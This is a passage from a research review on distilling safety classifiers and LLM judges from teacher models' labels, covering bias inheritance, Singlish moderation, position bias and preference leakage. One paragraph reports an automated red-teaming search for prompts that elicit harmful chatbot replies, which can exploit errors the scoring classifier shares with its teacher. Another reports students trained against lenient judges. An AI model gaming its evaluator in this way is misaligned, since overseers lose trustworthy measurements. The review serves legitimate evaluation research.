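| ToxicChat | 0.486 | 0.655 | 0.612 | 0.628 |
| HarmBench | 0.855 | 0.860 | 0.838 | 0.833 |
| WildGuard's test set | 0.685 | 0.750 | 0.751 | 0.758 |
| Average | 0.708 | 0.748 | 0.727 | 0.736 |

The student scores higher than its teacher on ToxicChat and WildGuard's test set and lower on the other two benchmarks. The teacher's scores vary by up to 0.018 between the paper's tables, which is too little to change that ranking. The student's scores are close to WildGuard's on all four benchmarks, and on all but HarmBench they are much closer to WildGuard's than to the teacher's. The labels and texts it shares with WildGuard may therefore have shaped it more than Llama Guard 3 did. However, similar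 F1 scores do not prove that the two models make similar errors, and Lee and colleagues did not report how much the errors overlap or train a student on WildGuard's data without the teacher.

The synthetic prompts raised average F1 by less than a point, about as much as scores varied between runs. They had a clearer effect on the area under the precision-recall curve, which rose from 0.796 to 0.836, compared with 0.772 for the teacher. This metric measures how well a classifier ranks harmful texts above harmless ones across all thresholds.

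In another experiment, Lee and colleagues used the student to train a model that searches for prompts to which a chatbot responds harmfully. Llama Guard 3 assigned the responses to that model's prompts an average probability of harm of 0.82. When Llama Guard 3 itself guided the search, the average was 0.99. These scores measure only agreement with the teacher, Llama Guard 3, which the paper calls the "oracle". If teacher and student misclassify the same harmless responses as harmful, the search can exploit that mistake and score well.

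*HarmAug* also compares student architectures more cleanly than Quickium's study does, because it trained every student with the same data and loss. Average F1 ranged from 0.644 for the smallest DeBERTa, with 71 million parameters, to 0.736 for the largest. Size explains only part of the spread. Excluding the parameters that store vocabulary, BERT-large is almost the same size as the largest DeBERTa, but it scored 0.686. A 494-million-parameter Qwen2 scored 0.691, although it was the largest student. Lee and colleagues did not report false positive rates, so it's unclear whether a small Qwen model would again have raised the fewest false alarms.

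## LionGuard, Singlish, and bias by dialect and group

A teacher is especially likely to make systematic errors on language it handles poorly. Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore, borrows heavily from Chinese, Malay and Tamil. In Singlish, "siao" means crazy, and "ceca", the abbreviation of a trade agreement with India, is a slur for Indians. A teacher that misinterprets such a word will probably do so repeatedly, and a student that recognises the word can learn the mistake.

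In *LionGuard*, Foo and Khoo (2024) had language models label Singlish comments and trained a safety classifier on the labels. They work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. The government now uses a successor, LionGuard 2.

### Three labellers and one prompt

Foo and Khoo collected 8.9 million comments from a local forum and Reddit, and sampled 138,000 of them. Half of the sample came from threads that were on controversial topics or contained certain words. The word list includes slurs, but also "indian", "filipino" and "foreign", so comments about these groups probably make up a larger share of the sample than of the forums.

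The labelling prompt had a glossary of slang, example comments with their labels, and an instruction to consider seven categories of harm one at a time and give reasons. Leaving out any of these parts made the labels worse. The prompt also included an instruction to flag anything with a 50% chance of being toxic.

Foo and Khoo considered GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 as labellers. Llama 2 flagged nearly everything. It described "po chai pills", a stomach remedy, as a possible sexual enhancement drug, and "ya loh", an expression of agreement, as a mild profanity. They dropped Llama 2 and kept the other three.

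The main classifier was trained only on the 99,597 comments (72%) that all three models labelled the same way. As with Qwen's vote, a mistake that all three models make stays in the labels. The models also read the same glossary and examples, so a misleading entry could have misled all three. For instance, the glossary defines "tiong" as people from China and notes that it may be derogatory. If that entry led all three models to flag neutral uses of the word, the vote would not have caught the error.

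### What 200 hard texts can show

The team chose the prompt, the models and the voting rule by comparing the models' labels with its own on 200 texts, 143 unsafe and 57 safe, which it had picked by hand as likely to be mislabelled by models. Such texts are useful for comparing labellers because models that all do well on easy texts may differ on hard ones. Llama 2 had a precision of 73% and a recall of 100% on this set, which means it flagged about 53 of the 57 safe texts.

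The set of 200 texts cannot be used to estimate how often a labeller is wrong on ordinary comments. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a precision of 83% on the set. If it caught 90% of the unsafe texts, it wrongly flagged about 26 of the 57 safe ones, a false positive rate of 46%. At that rate, nearly nine in ten flags would be wrong in the full dataset, where the models labelled about 6% of comments unsafe. The real rate must be lower because ordinary safe comments are much easier to classify than these 57, but it is impossible to tell from this set how much lower.

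The team could also include only the kinds of mistake it had thought of, and 57 safe texts are too few to compare false alarms across ethnic groups or slang words. The team chose the combination using these same texts, so its results on them are probably somewhat better than they would be on new ones.

Foo and Khoo also paid 95 crowd workers to label 11,997 of the comments, with three workers per comment. All three workers agreed on whether a comment was safe for only 52.9% of comments. On the 3,332 comments where the workers were unanimous and the models were too, the workers and models agreed 94.1% of the time. But these are only 28% of the labelled comments, and presumably the easiest ones. Agreement is also easy to reach when a harm is rare. Agreement on self-harm was 100%, but the models had found self-harm in only 82 of the 138,000 comments, so we would expect about seven cases in the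 crowd sample.

The finished classifier uses a general embedding model to turn a text into a list of numbers, then passes those numbers to a simple linear classifier. On held-out comments, its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.819, compared with 0.675 for OpenAI's moderation service, 0.588 for Perspective API and 0.459 for Llama Guard. The three teachers also labelled these comments, so the scores measure agreement with the teachers.

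The policy gave LionGuard a further advantage. Of the 8,375 comments labelled unsafe, 7,295 (87%) were labelled "toxic", which covers rude or profane language. OpenAI's service has no matching category, so it may have passed many of these comments because its policy allows them, regardless of how well it handles Singlish.

### LionGuard 2

In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) changed both the labellers and the policy. They compared six newer models with six human annotators, using a statistical test of whether a model can replace a person, and kept Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. This is a better basis for choosing models than one team's agreed verdicts because it accounts for how much people differ. They again dropped texts on which the three models disagreed.

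The new policy follows Singapore's list of protected traits, which leaves out sexuality. The labelling prompt therefore defines abuse about someone's sexuality as an insult, not hate. An audit of the hate category alone would show a gap by sexual orientation caused by the written policy rather than a teacher model's misreading.

The student trained on 26,207 texts, mostly local comments. With local comments alone it reached an average F1 of 80.3%, and with public English datasets alone 45.3%, so the local texts account for most of its performance. These are its F1 scores next to those of other classifiers:

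| | LionGuard 2 | LionGuard 1 | OpenAI | AWS | Azure | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own test set | 77.0 | 53.7 | 54.7 | 57.1 | 53.8 | 27.1 |
| RabakBench, Singlish | 88.1 | 58.4 | 64.0 | 69.6 | 66.0 | 55.2 |
| BeaverTails, English | 73.7 | 35.0 | 65.4 | 76.4 | 54.6 | 68.2 |
| OpenAI's moderation benchmark, English | 70.5 | 55.8 | 77.1 | 77.4 | 70.6 | 82.2 |

LionGuard 2 leads by about 20 points on its own test set, which its teacher models labelled, and on RabakBench, which the same team built around the same policy. It does less well on the two English benchmarks from other developers, coming second to AWS on BeaverTails and beating only the original LionGuard on OpenAI's benchmark.

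The original LionGuard's lead over OpenAI's service may depend on which models labelled the test set. On a test set labelled by the same models as its training data, LionGuard's precision and recall imply an F1 of 71%, against 64% for OpenAI's service. On LionGuard 2's test set, which different models labelled, an updated version of the original LionGuard scored 53.7% and OpenAI's service 54.7%. We would expect this if a test favours classifiers trained on labels from the models that labelled it. But the texts and the policy also changed, and OpenAI had updated its service, so the change of labellers may not fully explain the result.

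Tan and colleagues also had native speakers of Chinese, Malay and Tamil write and label 391 test cases, many of them deliberately tricky. The last column of this table shows the accuracy a classifier would get by flagging every case as unsafe, calculated from the number of unsafe cases.

| Accuracy | LionGuard 2 | Azure | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 85.5% | 81.2% | 83.8% |
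| Malay | 79.5% | 70.5% | 83.7% |
| Tamil | 40.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| All | 70.6% | 72.6% | 79.0% |

Azure scores slightly higher overall, but only because of Tamil, where its accuracy is exactly what it would get by flagging every case. Only 82 of the test's 391 cases are safe, so accuracy is a poor measure of false alarms. The test also has no Singlish section, although its writers could mix in slang. The test whose labels clearly came from people therefore does not directly test the dialect GovTech built the classifier for.

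LionGuard 2 is weaker in Tamil than in its other languages, probably for reasons that have little to do with the teachers' labels. The training data contains almost no Tamil, and every embedding model that Tan and colleagues tried did poorly on the language. When they added machine-translated Malay and Tamil comments to the Singlish data, F1 on RabakBench's Tamil texts fell from 50.9% to 23.1%. They suspect that the translations often lost the toxicity of the originals.

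### Labels that change with the annotator in the prompt

Neither LionGuard study compares errors on texts about different groups. Several other studies look for bias related to identity, but most test only a labeller and do not train a student on its labels.

In *Investigating Annotator Bias in Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection*, Das, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had four models label the same 3,003 tweets under different annotator identities, such as Muslim or not Muslim. Between 4% and 12% of the labels changed when the identity did. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs, which repeating an identical prompt would measure.

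Llama 3.1 agreed with human labels on 55% of the tweets when the prompt mentioned the annotator's religion, whether it described the annotator as Muslim or non-Muslim. Agreement was about 80% when the prompt mentioned disability, whether or not the annotator had one. On a second dataset, the model's accuracy barely changed with the prompt. The low score therefore doesn't reflect a Muslim point of view. A more likely cause is an odd reaction to one word in the prompt.

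Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) ran a similar test in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, using 17 models and 5,000 comments in Bangla (Bengali). GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 31.45% of its labels depending on whether the prompt described the annotator as a journalist. Qwen 2.5, a much smaller model, changed as few as 0.86% when the description switched between "female" and "not female". But its F1 as a female annotator was only about 41%, so its labels were consistent but not accurate. The models chose among six labels, five of them for kinds of harmful speech, and some of the changes must have been from one kind of harm to another, which would not affect a safe-or-unsafe verdict.

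Both studies measure only teachers, and they vary the identity of the supposed annotator. For a safety classifier, the question is usually whether the teacher makes more mistakes on texts about, or by, a certain group. A developer who never mentions an annotator's identity avoids the effect the studies found, but the teacher may still make more of these mistakes for some groups. The studies do show that a teacher's labels can depend on details of the prompt that have nothing to do with the text. A student trained on labels from one version of the prompt will learn whatever errors that version produces.

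### A bias followed into trained students

In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) trained student models on labels from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, each of which labelled a quarter of about 58,000 Bengali social media comments. People and all four models labelled the same 500 comments. People called 46 of the 500 hateful, while Claude flagged 26, Gemini 11, Grok 10 and ChatGPT 9. On average, the models missed 79.9% of the comments that people called hateful.

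The instructions partly explain this result. Both the models and the human annotators had to answer "No" when unsure, but the models' prompt also asked them to prefer neutral labels "where appropriate", which may account for some of the difference. The result therefore applies to these models with this prompt, and other instructions might have led them to flag much more of the hate speech.

The researchers trained more than 40 students on the models' labels and scored several of the best on the 500 human-labelled comments. They used macro-F1, here the average of the F1 for hateful comments and the F1 for the rest. On test comments labelled by the teachers, the three students in this comparison had scored between 0.71 and 0.77. On the human labels they scored 0.48 or 0.49, about what a classifier would get by never flagging anything. For one of them, Mistral Nemo, the published accuracy and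 macro-F1 imply that it found one of the 46 hateful comments, whereas the teachers had found about nine on average. (The other two have a reported accuracy of 93%, which is too high for their macro-F1, so one of those figures is probably wrong.)

If the teachers answered "No" to most hateful comments of a recognisable kind, the tipping point could explain why the student did worse than they did. Pramanik and colleagues conclude that the student inherits the bias through training, whatever its architecture.

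Another of their results weakens that conclusion. They also scored the students against Claude's labels for the same 500 comments, and the macro-F1 was again 0.48 or 0.49. The students missed nearly all the comments that Claude flagged, including those it flagged correctly, which inheriting Claude's mistakes can't explain. Only about one in twenty training comments was labeled hateful, so the students may have learned too little about hateful comments. A control student trained on human labels could have separated the two causes, but the study didn't include one. The study shows a bias in the teachers and a similar, larger failure in the students, but it doesn't establish how much of the students' failure came from the teachers' bias.

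### Gaps between groups in working systems

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, audited four closed commercial classifiers: OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective API, and services from Google Cloud and Clarifai. They compared how often each classifier flagged online comments that mention different groups, defined by gender, ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation. If a classifier flags 30% of comments that mention gay people and 20% of those that mention straight people, the gap, called the demographic parity difference, is 0.10.

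Sexual orientation produced the widest gaps for all four classifiers, and OpenAI's had the largest. Even an accurate classifier will show a gap if comments about gay people are abusive more often than comments about other groups. Achara and Chhabra partly allowed for this by also comparing comments with a similar tone toward the groups. A small gap doesn't prove that a classifier is good, because one that flags at random has almost no gap. Google's service had the smallest gaps, and it also flagged a larger share of comments than the others.

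The audit tests only finished classifiers. Achara and Chhabra note that OpenAI used GPT-4 in training its service, but they didn't run GPT-4 on the same comments. The gap could therefore come from GPT-4's labels, other training data or the comments themselves. Tests that swap one identity term for another in the same sentence avoid the problem of differences between comments.

The TikTok paper *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a model that the company uses to label training data for the smaller models that act on videos. The labeller checks each video against detailed guidelines, and can look up example videos and zoom in on part of a frame. For sexually suggestive content, its F1 ranged from 72.4% to 79.1% across the five largest language groups. In the weakest group it wrongly flagged 13.2% of acceptable videos,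 against the paper's comparison figure of 8.6%.

The paper does not specify what the 8.6% covers, but it matches the overall false positive rate calculated from the paper's published precision and recall. The test had 778 acceptable videos. If 150 of them belonged to the weakest group, the labeller would have wrongly flagged about 20 of those, compared with 13 at the overall rate. That is a difference of only seven videos, and the group was singled out as the worst of five, so chance may explain part of the gap.

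If the labeller has a real gap between groups, a student trained on its labels could widen that gap if the labeller usually flags something recognisable, such as a regional style of dress, or narrow it if the extra false alarms are scattered. The published rates cover only the labeller, so they don't show which happens. Chen and colleagues send the labeller's uncertain cases to people, which should remove some of its errors but not the confident ones. They decided against having several models vote because a second or third model often gave the same label as the first. That is also a reason for caution about LionGuard's unanimous votes.

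### People who share the bias

Human labels can be biased by group as well. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, analysed 135,556 labels that 8,472 people had given to social media posts, along with the annotators' backgrounds and the groups that the posts attacked. They compared annotators who had a certain attribute with those who lacked it, on the same posts. Let O be the number of comparisons in which the first set of annotators gave the more severe label, and U the number in which they gave the milder one. The intensity of the bias is

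I = (O − U) / (O + U),

which runs from −1 to 1, and its prevalence is the share of all comparisons in which the labels differ. With 200 comparisons, O = 30 and U = 10, the intensity is 0.5 and the prevalence 20%.

Giorgi and colleagues found that such differences were widespread but varied greatly in strength and prevalence. The measure requires no correct answer, so it can show that two groups of people judge differently but not which group is wrong. The researchers also asked language models to answer as annotators with the same attributes, and the models' biases differed markedly from those of the people they were imitating. A developer therefore cannot replace the members of a group with a model told to answer as one of them.

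Of the 95 crowd workers who checked LionGuard's labels, 89% were Chinese, 5% Malay and 3% Indian. If they all labelled equally many comments, only about 9% of comments had an Indian worker among their three labellers, and few of the comments that use "ceca" would be among them. The workers tended to flag more than the models did. Foo and Khoo cite earlier research in which amateurs were more likely than experts to label texts as hate speech, so the extra flags don't necessarily mark harm that the models missed.

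Replacing a teacher model with annotators who don't know the dialect can therefore change the bias without removing it. Suppose 1,000 harmless Singlish comments contain "siao", and the teacher flags 60% of them. A student that can recognise the word but not tell the comments apart will follow the majority label and flag all 1,000. It will do the same if it is trained on labels from annotators in another country who flag 70%. Singlish speakers might flag only 5%, and a student trained on their labels would pass every comment. Bias against African American English could persist in the same way if the annotators don't speak it.

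The choice of annotators also affects whether anyone notices the problem. The student that flags every "siao" shows no inherited bias when compared with the annotators from abroad, because training on their labels would have produced the same errors. A test set they labeled would also count most of the student's false alarms as correct.

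## JudgeLM and other judges trained on GPT-4's comparisons

The classifiers discussed so far judge one text at a time. Developers who compare chatbots often use a judge that reads a question with two answers and picks the better one. Several of these judges also learned from GPT-4's verdicts, and researchers have tested them in ways they have rarely tested safety classifiers, for example by training different architectures on the same labels.

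JudgeLM is an early example of a judge trained on GPT-4's comparisons. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) collected answers from 11 open models to 105,000 questions, then had GPT-4 score two answers to each question and explain the scores. They fine-tuned versions of Vicuna, an open chat model, with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on 100,000 of these judgements. JudgeLM writes the two scores first and gives reasons only if the user wants them.

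The largest JudgeLM model agreed with GPT-4 on about 90% of held-out pairs. Zhu and colleagues call this better than agreement between people, which reached at most 82% on another benchmark. But the 90% measures how well a model copies the labeller it was trained on, which is different from how often people agree with each other. Zhu and colleagues also say they re-annotated the held-out labels to match human preference, but their main results table lists GPT-4's annotations as the ground truth.

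### Position, knowledge and format

A judge has a position bias if it favours an answer for coming first or second. Zhu and colleagues measured this by having each judge compare the same two answers in both orders.

| | Same verdict in both orders | Favours the first answer | Favours the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (teacher) | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.1% |
| JudgeLM 7B, 3,500 examples | 73.5% | 19.8% | 6.7% |
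| The same, with swapped copies | 78.9% | 15.3% | 5.8% |
| JudgeLM 7B, 100,000 examples | 82.6% | 12.3% | 5.1% |
| JudgeLM 33B, 100,000 examples | 87.9% | 6.9% | 5.2% |

GPT-4 favors the second answer and every student model favors the first, so the students did not inherit their bias from GPT-4. Their bias shrinks as the student model and the training set grow, as we would expect if it came from the base model and training on GPT-4's labels gradually reduced it.

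The remedy was to add a copy of each training example with the answers and their scores swapped. This also removes the teacher's own position bias from the labels. Let t(A, B) be the probability that GPT-4 prefers answer A when A comes first, and t(B, A) the probability that it prefers B when B comes first. With swapped copies, the student's target for A in first place is

[t(A, B) + 1 − t(B, A)] / 2.

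If GPT-4 picks the first of two equally good answers 45% of the time, averaging its preference for one answer over both orders gives a training target of (0.45 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.5, which removes the bias toward the second answer. The developer needs no human labels for this, because the order of the answers should never matter. Developers have no similar rule for deciding in advance which banter is harmless.

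Knowledge bias arises when the judge lacks the information needed to assess an answer. Zhu and colleagues added a reference answer to the prompt and had GPT-4 judge every pair again. The scores changed for most pairs, so the original labels depended heavily on GPT-4's stored knowledge. A student trained on them could learn GPT-4's factual mistakes. The small student's agreement with GPT-4 rose from 75.9% to 80.2% when both training and testing included references, but this may only mean that GPT-4's verdicts are easier to predict when it has a reference.

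The third problem, format bias, came from how the student was trained, not from the teacher's verdicts. When the prompt included references, a student trained without them agreed with GPT-4 on only 73.1% of pairs and favoured the first answer in 29.4%. Removing the references from a random part of the training data brought agreement to 80.4% with references in the prompt and 76.9% without.

### Four judges on each other's tests

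Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, ran JudgeLM and three other fine-tuned judges on each other's tests. Prometheus, which grades single answers, was trained on labels from GPT-4, and PandaLM on labels from GPT-3.5. Huang and colleagues list Auto-J's training labels as human. The table shows agreement with the test labels, except on Prometheus's test, where it shows the correlation between scores.

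| | JudgeLM's test (GPT-4 labels) | Prometheus's test (GPT-4 labels) | PandaLM's test (human labels) | Auto-J's test (human labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4% | 0.40 | 68.2% | 45.3% |
| Prometheus 13B | 54.2% | 0.86 | 45.3% | 47.8% |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4% | 0.42 | 69.0% | 40.0% |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8% | 0.61 | 72.2% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 84.2% | 0.74 | 75.8% | 56.9% |

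Huang and colleagues conclude that each judge performs about as well as GPT-4 on its own test and falls behind it on others. The source of the test labels also seems to matter. JudgeLM and Prometheus come within two points of GPT-4 or beat it on their own tests, which GPT-4 labelled, while PandaLM and Auto-J trail it by about seven and three points on theirs, which humans labelled. Four judges are too few to settle this, and PandaLM had a weaker teacher. Prometheus could beat GPT-4 on GPT-4's own labels because an earlier version of GPT-4 produced them, and Prometheus fits them better than the newer version does.

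The gap widens on unfamiliar tasks. JudgeLM correctly picked the safer of two responses from SALAD-Bench 82.5% of the time, compared with 98.8% for GPT-4. The LLMBar benchmark includes pairs in which the wrong answer looks more polished. On its four adversarial sets, JudgeLM scored between 23% and 47%, worse than guessing, while GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%. GPT-4 made fewer than half as many errors as JudgeLM on each set, so most of JudgeLM's errors were not copies of GPT-4's.

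A shortcut could explain the errors on adversarial pairs. Suppose the more polished answer is better in 90% of training pairs, and GPT-4 labels every pair correctly. A student that can detect polish but not correctness learns to pick the more polished answer. It then agrees with GPT-4 on 90% of ordinary pairs but gets every adversarial pair wrong, because in those the more polished answer is worse. It would have learned the same shortcut from human labels, so this bias is not inherited from GPT-4.

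Judges also lose accuracy on new material even when the verdicts they were trained on are correct. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used maths and exam questions with known answers. A teacher model wrote the explanations, but its judgements were checked against those answers. On the maths questions, every judge trained on older models' responses did worse on newer models' responses, and retraining on newer responses improved scores by up to 7.6 percentage points. A drop in accuracy on material unlike the training data is therefore weak evidence that a judge inherited bias from its teacher.

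### Students that agree with each other

Huang and colleagues next trained three models on the same labels: a Vicuna model that writes its verdict as text, a Vicuna model that outputs only a class, and a DeBERTa classifier about a twentieth of the size. They scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% on JudgeLM's test. The two classifiers don't produce GPT-4's written reasons, but they predict its verdicts about as well as the text-generating model does.

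The student judges also agree with each other more than with GPT-4. With one model's verdicts as the labels for scoring another, F1 was 83 to 85 between students and 64 to 65 between a student and GPT-4. This comparison again used the newer version of GPT-4, but the students' F1 against the original teacher's stored labels was still only 68 to 72.

Students trained on the same labels should behave this way, since each learns the majority verdict for every kind of pair it can recognise. Two students that flag all the banter agree perfectly, although each disagrees with the teacher on 400 texts. They have learned the regular patterns in the labels, but not necessarily the reasoning behind any single label. Students trained on one set of human labels would also agree with each other, so the pattern alone does not reveal a bias. Still, as with the classifiers trained on WildGuard's data, a second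 student's agreement adds little evidence that a verdict is correct. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) makes the general point that agreement cannot show whether two models reached a verdict independently.

The fine-tuned judges also responded poorly to new instructions. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on its own test from 82.4% to 68.6%. Because a prompt about toxicity or factual accuracy barely changed Auto-J's scores, Huang and colleagues conclude that it had lost the ability to follow instructions. But in their own SALAD-Bench results, a prompt about safety raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%, which contradicts that conclusion.

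*How2Everything* (2026) allows a firmer estimate of how many errors a judge shares with its teacher. It trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on 73,000 of GPT-5's verdicts about whether a set of instructions contains a serious failure. On a human-labelled test, the judge disagreed with the human majority on 19.5% of items but with GPT-5 on only 9.5%. GPT-5 must therefore have made the same error on at least 10% of items, which is more than half of the judge's errors. These figures don't show whether the judge learned those errors from GPT-5 or would have made them anyway, and some may be on items where people disagree.

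### Irrelevant cues and confident errors

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, March 2026) tested 12 biases on pairs of answers that people had already compared. To test for length bias, for example, a model shortened the better answer and padded the worse one. JudgeLM judged 2,406 of 4,504 pairs correctly at first. Changes like these turned 763 of those correct verdicts (32%) into errors.

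The rate was 24% to 42% for the four fine-tuned judges that write out their verdicts, and 10% to 35% for seven general models with a judging prompt. Zhou and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning encourages judges to rely on surface features, but the models' size and age explain at least part of the gap. Selene, a fine-tuned judge with 8 billion parameters, had a rate of 24%, and Qwen3-8B with only a prompt had 22%. None of the four fine-tuned judges was built on one of the seven prompted models, so comparing the two groups does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning. A Skywork judge that outputs only scores was fine-tuned from Qwen3-8B, and the cues swayed it less than they swayed Qwen3-8B on all nine biases for which both were tested.

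The cues did sway JudgeLM's verdicts, since 32% of its right verdicts became wrong and only 13% of its wrong verdicts became right. Some verdicts might still have flipped at random, because JudgeLM's original accuracy was only 53%, close to guessing.

Newer general models may pass on less verbosity bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a verbosity bias of at most 0.010 in 21 current judges, about a tenth of the effects that studies reported in 2023. A student trained on 2023 labels does not benefit until someone relabels its data.

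Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied two judges that return only probabilities: Jev, the commercial model that served as a safety judge in Lee and colleagues' experiment, and Perplexity's Decider. Language-model judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as these two. The researchers compared each cheap judge's 84 most confident errors on graded scales with the verdicts of three language-model judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

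| | Jev's errors | Decider's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model verdicts that repeat the error | 242 of 252 (96.0%) | 218 of 252 (86.5%) |
| Expected if errors were independent | 50.3% | 47.9% |

These figures do not show that the cheap judges inherited their errors. The Decider's training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol, a sibling of the OpenAI judge in the test, to label some synthetic examples, but how many is unknown. Jev's training data is secret. Human disagreement could also account for many of the repeated errors, since 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors on items with several human ratings were on items where the raters disagreed.

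A larger model is a poor safeguard against a smaller judge's confident errors. Developers often let the smaller judge decide the cases it is confident about and send the rest to the larger model. Rao and Callison-Burch found that this gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when the confidence threshold was chosen on the test data. The confident errors never reach the larger model, which would have repeated most of them.

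### Preference leakage

A teacher can also influence a student through the text it writes. In *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The large models then judged the students against one another. Preference leakage is the extra credit a judge gives a student because the judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training data. The two can be related in three ways:

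- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, through fine-tuning or training on its outputs.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

Let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives the student of model i, and let A(i, j) be the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j). The preference leakage score for two models is

½ × { [W(i, i) − A(i, j)] / A(i, j) + [W(j, j) − A(j, i)] / A(j, i) }.

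In one test, GPT-4o gave its own student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student only 36.8%. The average is 45.95%, so GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above it. Gemini gave its own student 63.2% and GPT-4o gave that student 44.9%, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above their average. The score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%.

Because the formula compares two judges on the same student, a student's quality alone does not raise the score. But it cannot identify which judge is biased, since both terms come from the same 18.3-point gap between the judges. These are the average scores on two benchmarks for the students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

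| Relation between judge and data generator | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a model trained on the judge's answers generated the training data for a new student model. The bias remained almost unchanged after this extra step.

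Much of the effect may come from Gemini. Across two base models, the pairs that included Gemini scored between 16.4% and 27.9%, while the pair of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 scored −0.1% and 1.7%. Gemini also showed the strongest bias on 100 questions that people judged as well. GPT-4o and Llama might also prefer similar answers, in which case the score would not measure a bias they share.

The preference seems to come partly from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, although a small classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer with 82.4% accuracy.

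Safety classifiers output verdicts rather than prose, so a judge has no writing style to prefer. In the closest experiment, GPT-4o and Gemini only chose between existing answers. The judges' bias score was 5.2% for students trained on those choices, compared with 23.6% for students trained on the models' own text.

Related models favour each other even without such training. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges from four open model families supported their own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges did. Controlling for human quality ratings did not reduce the effect, but controlling for how predictable each answer was to the judge reduced it by 61%, which suggests that judges prefer familiar text. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) also found a preference for related models in most of its comparisons across seven languages.

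Not every study finds leakage. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) tested two student models trained on text from Claude to give dental hygiene advice. If a Claude judge favoured such text, its scores should have risen relative to a GPT judge's as the training set grew. No measure showed this rise in both students. The test would miss a preference that was already at full strength with the smallest training set, 1,000 examples.

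### Choosing the examiner

An examiner related to the teacher can rank safety classifiers wrongly when it shares the teacher's mistakes. Suppose two students differ only on the 1,000 harmless banter texts, which one flags and the other passes. If the examiner wrongly flags 550 of them, the worse student disagrees with it on 450 texts and the better one on 550, so the worse student scores higher. If the examiner flags only 300, the better student scores higher. The ranking reverses whenever the examiner misjudges more than half of the texts on which the students differ. This is more likely when the examiner comes from the teacher's family, although the studies of voting found that unrelated models also share many errors.

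Training against a judge can make the problem worse. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) trained student models by trial and error, with a judge's verdict as the reward. On the training questions, judges rewarded their own students' wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, a student trained with a lenient Qwen judge gave 18 wrong answers per 100, compared with 11 for one trained with the answer key. The same judge would count many of those wrong answers as correct.

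A developer can use one model to label the training data and an unrelated one to evaluate the student. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) did this with Llama 3 and Yi 1.5, but acknowledges that the two probably share training data and therefore some social assumptions. The developer can also correct the evaluator's scores. Li and colleagues estimated a judge's bias on a separate set of similar comparisons and adjusted its verdicts to compensate. This reduced the gap between errors that favoured the related student and errors that favoured its rival, measured against human labels, from 17.8 to 7.3 points. When they instead told the judge to be impartial, the gap was 18.3.

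## The same classifier trained on human labels and on model labels

Most of the studies so far included no control student trained on the same texts with human labels. Researchers in social science and hate speech detection have compared classifiers trained on human labels with classifiers trained on model labels, mainly to find out whether they still need to pay annotators.

### Fourteen tasks from social science

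*Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (Pangakis and Wolken, 2024) uses 14 yes-or-no tasks from five published studies, such as deciding whether a speech in the US Congress is about immigration or whether a post is hate speech. The original researchers kept their labels in password-protected archives, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised them, though it may have been trained on some of the texts.

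For each task, Pangakis and Wolken adjusted GPT-4's prompt using 250 human-labelled texts, then had GPT-4 label another 1,000 texts that also had human labels. They fine-tuned small pretrained models on either the human labels or GPT-4's labels for those 1,000 texts and tested them on another 1,000 human-labelled texts.

| Median over 14 tasks | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 itself | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
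| BERT, human labels | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| BERT, GPT-4 labels | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| DistilBERT, human labels | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| DistilBERT, GPT-4 labels | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| RoBERTa, human labels | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| RoBERTa, GPT-4 labels | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

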